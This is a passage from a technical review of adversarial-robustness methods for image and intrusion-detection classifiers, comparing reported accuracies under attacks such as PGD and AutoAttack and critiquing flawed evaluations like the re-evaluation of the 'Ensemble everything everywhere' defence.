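| Logit pairing | +5.4 points | 49.55% | 48.64% |
| TRADES | +5.5 points | 53.58% | 53.50% |

A steady gain of more than five points shrank to 1.3 points in one case and disappeared in the other two. For ordinary adversarial training, an adaptive version of PGD that attacks the training loss, including its scale and margin, produced the lowest accuracy. This attack lowered 20-step accuracy from 59.36% to 55.25%, and running it for 500 steps lowered accuracy to 52.54%. Clean accuracy was 0.6 points below the baseline's.

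The missing scale probably explains why standard PGD did so badly. At test time, the network applies the softmax directly to the cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and without the scale these probabilities are similar. In the example above, the more distant wrong class has two-thirds of the weight of the nearest one, compared with about 0.2% when $s = 15$. An attack on the unscaled cosines therefore pushes towards every wrong class at once, although it needs to reach only one.

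The ablation fits this explanation. Under standard 20-step PGD, the baseline had 53.97% accuracy. Normalising only the features gave 54.46%, normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, and normalising both gave 58.95%. If only one is normalised, the other can still grow and sharpen the softmax. The jump may therefore mean that standard PGD stopped working properly once both were normalised. Repeating the ablation with the adaptive attack would show whether it did.

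The embedding also added little under the black-box attack SPSA. After 80 iterations, accuracy with adversarial training was 65.67% without the embedding and 65.97% with it. The paper's largest white-box gains are on ImageNet, where a 50-layer network's accuracy rose from 31.39% to 39.85% under 50-step PGD at 4/255. With 1,000 classes, an attack on unscaled cosines would be even less focused than on CIFAR-10.

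The wide network with hypersphere embedding had 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues gave no AutoAttack result for the same network without the embedding. A TRADES network of similar size in Singh and colleagues' comparison scored 52.94%, but it came from a different paper and training run.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues later trained 18-layer networks with and without hypersphere embedding, using the same schedule and the original values of $s$ and $m$. On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.20% to 47.29% and clean accuracy from 83.78% to 80.28%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.98% to 25.73% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. They ran it as a competitor to their own method and did not retune it for the smaller network, so the CIFAR-10 results may make it look weaker than it is. Even so, neither result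 is close to a five-point gain.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) argues that existing versions of adversarial training combine poorly with hypersphere embedding because they were not designed for it and ignore much of the information in the angles. The paper adds two regularisation terms that use this information. It justifies them intuitively and gives no guarantee of robustness.

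### Prototypes that ignore the attack

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues designed Adv-DPNP to avoid a possible flaw in earlier combinations of feature losses and adversarial training. If prototypes follow the features of attacked images, the attack can displace them. Adv-DPNP therefore updates its prototypes only on clean images and trains the rest of the network on both clean and attacked ones.

Each prototype $c_j$ is also the classifier's weight vector for its class, and has a fixed length of 40. For an image with features $f(x)$, the basic loss is cross-entropy plus a center-loss term:

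$$L_P(x) = -\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda_P}{2}\,\|f(x) - c_y\|_2^2$$

With $x'$ as the attacked version of $x$, the full loss for one image is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\Big[L_P(x) + L_P(x') + \lambda_A\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big] + \lambda_N L_N$$

The KL term measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities, as in TRADES. The last term, $L_N$, pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour, most strongly when the two are close. Because the prototypes have a fixed length, training cannot lower this term by lengthening them without limit, as it could with the loss of Mustafa and colleagues.

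All the networks in the comparison were 18-layer ResNets with the same training schedule. MART is a version of adversarial training that puts extra weight on images the network misclassifies.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
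| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adv-DPNP scored 1.0 point higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-100. It beat TRADES by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, and on CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind two other methods. Each result is from a single run, so differences this small could come from the random starting weights.

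Adv-DPNP was 3.3 points more accurate than TRADES on clean CIFAR-10 images and 1.8 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images, with about the same robustness. The prototypes may not be responsible for this improvement, because the method also trains directly on clean images, which plain adversarial training does not, and adds a consistency penalty. The paper does not include an ablation that removes only the two prototype terms, which would show what they contribute.

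The tests showed little sign of gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered accuracy by less than a point, and attacking the full Adv-DPNP loss instead of the cross-entropy made almost no difference. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another three to four points, about as much as it did for plain adversarial training.

The feature measurements are unusually informative because the robustness is probably real. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between any two class vectors rose from 64.9 degrees with adversarial training to 94.5 degrees with Adv-DPNP, close to the maximum of 96.4. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 53.0 to 89.5 degrees, where the maximum is about 90.6. If the network's sensitivity had stayed the same, the wider angle on CIFAR-10 would have raised the minimum-angle bound by 37% for features that lie exactly on their class vector. Robust accuracy rose by one point with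 this almost perfect arrangement of the class vectors.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues divided the angular spread of features within each class by the spread between classes, so a lower ratio means tighter and better-separated clusters. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was 0.58 for adversarial training and 1.56 for TRADES, yet TRADES was slightly more robust.

### Removing the nearest rival's direction

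Singh and colleagues modify the forward pass during training. For each image, attacked or clean, their method finds the nearest example of another class in the batch and is meant to remove the component of the image's vector that points in that example's direction. The network must then classify the image from what remains, which should teach it not to rely on directions that classes share.

If $z$ is the image's vector and $n$ is its nearest rival's, removing a fraction $\lambda$ of the projection would give

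$$z - \lambda\,\frac{z^\top n}{\|n\|_2^2}\,n$$

But the formula in the paper is

$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\,\frac{z^\top n}{\|z\|_2^2}\,z$$

which subtracts a multiple of $z$ from itself. Take $z = (4, 3)$ and $n = (5, 0)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Proper projection removal gives $(0, 3)$ and eliminates everything the two vectors have in common. The printed formula gives $(0.8, 0.6)$, which points in the same direction as before and is only shorter.

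The experiments used $\lambda = 0.001$, so in this example the operation as printed would shorten the vector by less than 0.1%. Singh and colleagues prove that the operation lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer, but it also shrinks the differences between the logits by the same factor, so the classifier is no harder to fool.

They added the method to MART. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, with TRADES for comparison.

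| Dataset and network | Clean, MART | Clean, with removal | AutoAttack, MART | AutoAttack, with removal | AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 80.70% | 81.26% | 47.49% | 49.14% | 49.37% |
| CIFAR-10, wide 34 layers | 84.17% | 83.53% | 51.10% | 51.33% | 52.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 55.03% | 55.43% | 25.13% | 26.31% | 24.71% |
| SVHN, 18 layers | 88.70% | 90.18% | 44.98% | 48.35% | 49.51% |

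The method beat MART in all four cases, but was less accurate than TRADES on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.65 points with the small network but only 0.23 with the wide one, where clean accuracy also fell by 0.64 points. The method did best on CIFAR-100, where it had the highest AutoAttack accuracy of the eight methods compared.

Singh and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications instead of retraining those methods, which can affect the comparison. For example, an 18-layer MART network has 47.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in their table and 48.18% in Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues', a gap of 0.7 points unrelated to projections.

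Their test of different values of $\lambda$ also raises doubts about the mechanism. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.14% and 54.82% as $\lambda$ varied a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The smallest value should remove almost nothing, yet even the lowest result in this range is slightly above MART's 54.02%. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, something else in the training probably produced the gain.

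### Classes with very few images

The largest gains come from datasets in which some classes are rare. Besides the angular penalty on the classifier's weight vectors, which spreads them evenly, Xian and colleagues change the attack used in training. They first train a small generator for each class, which turns random codes into feature vectors resembling those of the class. The training attack then maximises

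$$L(x + \delta, y) - \lambda\,d_y\big(f(x + \delta)\big)$$

where $d_y$ is the squared distance from the perturbed features to the nearest vector that the generator for class $y$ can produce. The attack therefore looks for images that the network misclassifies although their features still resemble the correct class. Xian and colleagues call the set of realistic features for a class its manifold, and they argue that attacks on rare classes otherwise wander into regions where no real images lie.

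The formulas do not quite match this description. The generator learns by minimising the squared distance between its output and a random image's features, but the random code is chosen independently of the image. The best output is therefore the class mean for every code, which would make $d_y$ the distance used in center loss. The sign of $d_y$ is also a problem. Training the network minimises the same expression that the attack maximises, so it can lower that expression by moving attacked features further from the class mean, which is the opposite of clustering. The implementation may avoid both problems, for example by leaving $d_y$ out of the weight update.

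Xian and colleagues ran the ablation on a version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class has 100 times as many training images as its rarest, and averaged the results over three runs. The last two columns give the average accuracy per class and the accuracy on rare classes.

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, per class | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
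| With manifold term | 56.3% | 27.6% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| With angular penalty | 56.5% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 14.9% |
| With both | 62.3% | 34.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |

The per-class column is the safest to rely on. Overall accuracy and average per-class accuracy would be identical on the standard CIFAR-100 test set, which has the same number of images in every class. Here they differ by 7 to 9 points, so the overall figures probably come from an imbalanced test set and are not comparable with ordinary CIFAR-100 results.

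The angular penalty alone raised per-class robust accuracy by 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of less than half a point, and did not reduce clean accuracy. This is the clearest gain from a geometric term in any of these studies. The attacks were not adapted to the method, but there is less reason to suspect gradient masking with a penalty on the final weight vectors than with a loss that reshapes the features.

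The result for the full method is harder to explain. The two terms raised overall accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.7 and 2.7 points separately, but by 8.7 points together. Clean accuracy hardly changed with either term alone but rose by 6.2 points with both. The terms may interact, but Xian and colleagues do not explain why the effect should be so large.

They tested only imbalanced datasets, where common classes dominate the training updates and push the weight vectors of rare classes together. The classifier then has small margins for the rare classes, and the angular penalty can correct this by spreading the vectors apart. After adversarial training on balanced classes, the vectors are much less crowded, so the penalty has less to correct. On the balanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP spread the class vectors almost as widely as possible but gained one percentage point or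 less of accuracy under AutoAttack.

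## Intermediate layers in adversarial training and in combined predictions

Most feature losses added to adversarial training act on the network's final features or the classifier's weights. The main evidence for supervising earlier layers as well is the ablation of the prototype conformity loss, which used a weak attack on networks without adversarial training. Some researchers have since supervised hidden layers during adversarial training. Others keep the training objective unchanged and combine predictions from several layers. Both approaches usually add classifiers inside the network, and a fair test has to attack these as well as the output.

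### Channel-wise activation suppressing

A convolutional layer applies many filters to its input, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared the channels that clean and attacked images activate. Attacked images activated the channels more evenly, including many that clean images of the same class rarely use. Adversarial training narrowed this difference but left some of the rarely used channels active.

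Their method, CAS, suppresses these channels. An auxiliary classifier averages each channel over the image and applies a linear layer to the averages. The layer's weights also indicate how important each channel is to each class. If $M_c$ is the weight vector for class $c$, the network multiplies each channel by the matching entry of $M_c$ before passing the activations on. Here $c$ is the true class during training and the auxiliary classifier's prediction at test time, when the true class is unknown.

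With $S$ auxiliary classifiers and an attacked image $x'$, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x') + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\text{CE}}^{(s)}(x')$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}^{(s)}$ is the cross-entropy of auxiliary classifier $s$.

Suppose three channels have averages of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the weights are $(1, 0.1, 0)$ for cats and $(0.2, 1, 1)$ for dogs. The auxiliary scores are 2.1 for cat and 1.9 for dog, so the network multiplies the channels by the cat weights and passes on $(2, 0.1, 0)$. If an attacker raises the third average to 0.8, the dog score becomes 2.2, so the network switches to the dog weights and passes on $(0.4, 1, 0.8)$. The gradient of the output does not reflect this jump, because it is computed with the choice of weights held fixed.

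An attacker should therefore target the auxiliary classifier too, and Bai and colleagues did so by attacking the joint loss. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an 18-layer ResNet at the end of training, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The margin attack is PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. NAttack is a black-box attack that queries the model up to 20,000 times per image, and they ran it on 1,000 images.

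| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Margin attack | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% | 60.46% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 45.05% |
| With CAS | 86.79% | 61.23% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 83.32% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 63.68% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 49.25% |
| With CAS | 85.83% | 65.21% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 79.42% |
| MART | 82.16% | 63.91% | 52.67% | 49.44% | 49.05% |
| With CAS | 86.95% | 63.64% | 54.37% | 63.16% | 81.93% |

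CAS raised accuracy under PGD by 1.7 to 3.2 points and also raised clean accuracy. The much larger gains in the last two columns are a warning sign. For TRADES with CAS, the margin attack left 67% accuracy and PGD left 56%, so on at least 11% of the images the margin attack missed an adversarial example that PGD found. The margin attack also lowered accuracy less than a single step of FGSM did. NAttack lowered accuracy the most on all three baselines but barely affected the networks with CAS.

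Bai and colleagues explain that CAS widens the gap between the scores of the correct class and other classes, which blocks attacks that try to close that gap. But when an attack fails where adversarial examples are known to exist, its failure is weak evidence of robustness. The results for FACM, a later method that also uses intermediate features, fit this reading. *FACM* (2022) reports higher accuracy than CAS under various white-box and black-box attacks, except NAttack.

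The baseline has the same clean and PGD accuracies as the last checkpoint in the study of class groups by Bai, Yan and colleagues, so the two are probably the same network. If they are, AutoAttack lowers the baseline's accuracy to 41.90%, and its PGD accuracy overstates its robustness by more than the 2.4 points that CAS added.

When the attack targeted only the auxiliary classifier, that classifier had 47.99% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.50% for the ordinary network's output. This is not very surprising, because CAS worked best at the end of the last block, where an auxiliary classifier averages the channels and applies a linear layer, just as the normal output layer of a ResNet-18 does. It is also trained to classify attacked images, as the output is in ordinary adversarial training.

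In one ablation, adding the auxiliary classifier without suppressing channels lowered accuracy under PGD to 44.20%, about two points below plain adversarial training, so the extra supervision alone did harm. In another, supervising more layers didn't help either. Robust accuracy was 48.88% with CAS at the fourth block, 47.84% at the third, and 48.27% at both. With CAS at the second block, it was only 40.26%, and clean accuracy dropped to 71.89%, much as the prototype loss had reduced accuracy when Mustafa and colleagues applied it to an early layer.

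*CIFS* (2021), a related method, promotes channels relevant to the prediction and suppresses harmful ones. Its results suggest that such gains may arise in the classes where adversarially trained networks are much less robust. In that study, an 18-layer ResNet correctly classified 16.7% of attacked cat images and 25.5% of attacked deer images, and reweighting the channels raised these figures by 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points under 20-step PGD.

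### The HSIC bottleneck

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, regularise every hidden layer without adding any classifier. They want each layer to keep information about the label and discard other information about the image. To measure how strongly two quantities depend on each other, they use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $n$ images it is

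$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_X H K_Z H)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here $K_X$ contains the similarity of every pair of images and $K_Z$ the similarity of every pair of feature vectors. The matrix $H$ subtracts averages. If $Z_j$ denotes the features at layer $j$ and $Y$ the labels, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \sum_j \Big[\lambda_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_j)\Big]$$

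where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss. The two HSIC terms use only the clean images in the batch.

With two images the formula becomes simple. If the images have similarity $a$ and their features have similarity $b$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = (1-a)(1-b)$. Suppose two labels have similarity 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For two images of the same class, the label term is zero and the penalty is $\lambda_x(1-a)(1-b)$, which falls as the features move together. For two images of different classes, it is

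$$\big(\lambda_x(1-a) - \lambda_y\big)(1-b)$$

In their CIFAR-10 ablation, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_x = 0.006$ and $\lambda_y = 0.05$. These values make the first factor negative, so the penalty falls as the features move apart. Here the regulariser acts as a clustering loss. Unlike the prototype conformity loss, it has a limit if the similarity measure is bounded, because the similarity between two feature vectors cannot fall below zero.

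Wang and colleagues also prove that a small $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z)$ limits how much a perturbation can change the output. This addresses sensitivity, which ordinary clustering losses ignore, but the theorem covers only binary classifiers with normally distributed inputs. As written, it bounds the average change when the same perturbation is added to every input, whereas a real attacker chooses a different perturbation for each image.

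The experiments are among the more careful on feature losses, with five training runs for each result. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 before and after adding the regulariser.

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 43.42% → 44.46% | 49.38% → 49.43% | 47.97% → 48.21% |
| CIFAR-10, wide 28 layers | 47.25% → 47.60% | 52.71% → 53.53% | 45.48% → 46.99% |
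| CIFAR-100, wide 28 layers | 20.91% → 21.61% | 26.91% → 27.46% | 25.09% → 25.21% |

The nine gains range from 0.05 to 1.5 points. Standard deviations between runs were 0.05 to 0.2 points, so most of the gains are probably real. The regulariser is used only during training and leaves no extra classifier in the trained model, so an attacker can target only the output.

The entry for the 18-layer network needs a correction. With plain adversarial training, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss reduced the network's accuracy to 41.17%, two points lower than AutoAttack did. With the regulariser, it reduced accuracy to 41.80%. These lower figures are tighter bounds on robust accuracy, and they shrink the regulariser's gain from 1.0 point to 0.6.

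The gain was larger on MNIST, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 86.62% to 91.57% for plain adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The gain over TRADES was only 0.3 points.

Without adversarial training, the regulariser raised the 18-layer network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 8.57% to 34.85%. MMC and the prototype loss had shown gains of similar size before AutoAttack removed them, and Wang and colleagues call the benefit without adversarial examples modest. In the ablation, training with cross-entropy and the label term, which separates the classes, gave 1.90% accuracy under PGD, lower than cross-entropy alone. The network seemed robust only when training also penalised dependence on the input.

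### Layer weights in an intrusion detector

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, applied layer-wise supervision to a network that classifies computer traffic as normal or malicious. The classifier has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Their method, LARAR, measures the vulnerability of layer $l$ by the relative change that an attack causes in its features:

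$$V_l = \text{average of } \frac{\|h_l(x') - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}$$

and minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{aux}} + L_{\text{grad}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + 0.3\sum_l w_l V_l$$

The cross-entropy term uses clean and attacked inputs, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ trains a linear classifier on each hidden layer using clean inputs. $L_{\text{grad}}$ penalises differences between the gradients for clean and attacked inputs, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ penalises differences between their last hidden features. The network learns the layer weights $w_l$ during training, which should regularise the more vulnerable layer more strongly.

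| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Adversarial training baseline | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

LARAR beat the baseline by about 4.5 points under both white-box attacks. In the ablation, auxiliary classifiers alone accounted for 1.3 points. But under attack, LARAR was less accurate than a detector that always gives the more common label. With only two classes, such a detector would be right at least half the time, and no perturbation could change its answer.

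Accuracy was also higher under PGD than under FGSM, which should not happen when PGD is run well. The listed settings explain why. The budget was 0.3 standard deviations per feature, but PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point. FGSM moved every feature by the full 0.3. The training attack used the same short steps, so the network may have trained on examples that were too weak.

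The adaptive weights do not work as intended. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_l$ is $0.3V_l$, which is never negative, so gradient descent keeps lowering both weights, which started at 1 and ended at −19.3 and −19.1. When a weight is negative, greater sensitivity lowers the loss, although the method was meant to penalise sensitivity. Nasir and colleagues took the small difference between the two weights as proof that training had found the more vulnerable layer.

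The length of training predicts these values almost exactly. The optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step if its gradient keeps the same sign and a similar size. Twenty epochs of about 1,030 batches each, at a learning rate of 0.001, would therefore lower a weight by about 20.6, from 1 to −19.6. Measured sensitivity did fall during training, by 20% in the first layer and 34% in the second, but the other loss terms are a more likely cause.

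Nasir and colleagues attacked only the final output and left adaptive attacks to future work. However, they also propose using the auxiliary classifiers as early exits, so that 20 to 30% of inputs get their label from a hidden layer. Attacking only the final output doesn't test the predictions made at these earlier exits, and an attacker can target whichever exit will decide the label, or all of them together. The paper also suggests flagging an input as adversarial when $V_l$ is high, but computing $V_l$ requires both the clean and attacked versions of the input, and a deployed detector receives only one of them.

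### A vote across layers

The second use of hidden layers relies on an observation that Su and colleagues also made, that attacked images still produce fairly normal features in a network's earlier layers. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence on this observation in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They took a 152-layer ResNet, trained a linear classifier on the features of each layer, and attacked the network's final output at 8/255. The classifiers at the last few layers failed, while the accuracy of the others fell only slightly.

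They then attacked the classifiers at individual layers. Accuracy at the attacked layer dropped to zero, but distant layers were mostly unaffected. An attack on an early, middle or late layer did not fool the layers in the other two groups.

Every targeted layer was therefore easy to fool. The defence relies on the layers failing separately. But an attack on one layer is not designed to disturb the others, so leaving them undisturbed does not show that a single perturbation cannot fool them all. The error-correcting codes of Verma and Swami depended on a similar assumption about separate classifiers.

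To make a joint attack harder, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the usual average of the class scores with a rule they call CrossMax. An average is easy to manipulate, because one classifier with an extreme score can outvote the rest. Suppose an attacker has fooled only the last of three layers into seeing a dog as a car:

| Layer | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 1 |
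| Last | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.3 |

The average picks the car. CrossMax instead takes three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. The rows become $(0, -1, -3)$, $(0, -3, -4)$ and $(-18, -20, 0)$.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from its column. Only the cat column changes, to 0, −2 and −19.
3. Take the median of each column, which gives 0 for dog, −2 for cat and −3 for car.

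The prediction is now "dog" because the last layer's extreme score has no more influence than any other layer's. In real networks, which have many layers, the developers use the third-highest score in each column instead of the median.

The defence also changes the input. It stacks copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, and adds random noise, shifts, and small changes in contrast and colour. The network receives all the copies at once.

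Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. On CIFAR-10, a network with the stacked input kept 41% accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255. Adding the vote across layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to 72%. The corresponding accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 25%, 46% and 48%. None of these networks had trained on adversarial examples, and the 48% on CIFAR-100 was five points above the best model then on RobustBench. Light adversarial training raised the best results to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

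The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so sampling error alone is about four points. Images optimised to raise a class's score came to resemble that class, which the developers saw as a sign of robustness. They also thought it very unlikely that the voting rule masked gradients.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that it did. They trained the defence with its released code, which produces a simpler model than the one behind the 72% claim. Their accuracy matched what the developers report for this simpler model. They then strengthened the attack in stages, on 100 test images at 8/255.

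| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made without the voting rule | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first tests overstated robustness for two main reasons. Random noise in the input changes the loss from one evaluation to the next, so a single gradient points in an unreliable direction. CrossMax's sorting and subtraction of maxima also make it hard for small steps to improve the attack. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial examples against a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence. These examples did much more damage than a direct attack, although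 they should have done less if the vote had provided genuine protection.

Testing the attack would have revealed the problem. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every input certainly had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of inputs, so its failures on the real defence were not evidence of robustness. They also conclude that a network is not necessarily robust when attacked images come to resemble the target class, since this network produced such images and was still easy to fool.

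The defence's accuracy of about 11% on CIFAR-10 is higher than an ordinary network's under attack, but far below the 48.20% that an adversarially trained 18-layer ResNet keeps under AutoAttack without voting across its layers. AutoAttack also has limits, since it overstated this defence's accuracy on the same dataset by 51 points.

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported almost no remaining robustness, but its attack exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack combined up to 20 rounds of PGD. It applied the limit to the change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and now save the adversarial images to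 disk and check them with a separate program, which catches errors of this kind. The accuracies in the table come from the corrected version.

Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which uses all 54 layers with classifiers, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort is one of the defence's developers, and he presents this figure as an upper bound without reporting how many images he tested. He argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an attacked image of a house that the model classified as a road and one of a sea that it classified as a mountain, and the audience mostly agreed with the model's labels. But the demonstration used only two images and a short list of possible answers. Only some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues display resemble the new class.

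### Middle layers of an ordinary network

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2025) claims that ordinary networks are already fairly robust if one takes the prediction from the right layers. The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and stored the average features of each class at each layer. They then measured the cosine similarity between a new image's features and these averages.

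One method treats an image as adversarial if its features match no class well across the layers. It then classifies that image by majority vote, using the nearest class centre at each of three middle layers. Other images get the network's normal prediction. This raised accuracy on attacked images from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.24% to 80.01%. The researchers compare this with an adversarially trained network that had 78.48% accuracy on clean images and 50.74% on attacked ones.

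Sun and colleagues generated their adversarial examples with 20 steps of APGD, which raised the cross-entropy of the network's ordinary output. The attack did not target the middle-layer classifier, the detector, the class centres or the vote. The 46.1% is therefore accuracy against transferred examples, like the 40% that Su and colleagues measured at an early layer. The attack was incomplete even against the output it targeted, since an ordinary network normally loses all its accuracy at 8/255.

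The comparison with adversarial training is also uneven, because the attack on that network targeted the output that decided its label. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against examples transferred from an ordinary network, so 46.1% is poor by comparison.

Sun and colleagues also used information about the attack in designing the method itself. They set the detection threshold by comparing clean and attacked images, and chose the middle layers by their accuracy on attacked images, although they write that the method uses no prior knowledge of adversarial examples.

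An adaptive attacker would push the features at the three voting layers towards the centre of a wrong class, as Tramèr and colleagues did against MMC. Sun and colleagues did not test this attack. In the closest available evidence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan directly attacked a middle-layer classifier in an ordinarily trained network and reduced its accuracy to zero. They used linear classifiers instead of class centres, and each attack had to fool only one layer instead of a majority of three. But neighbouring layers tended to fail together in their experiments, so a vote among three adjacent blocks is unlikely to be much harder to defeat.
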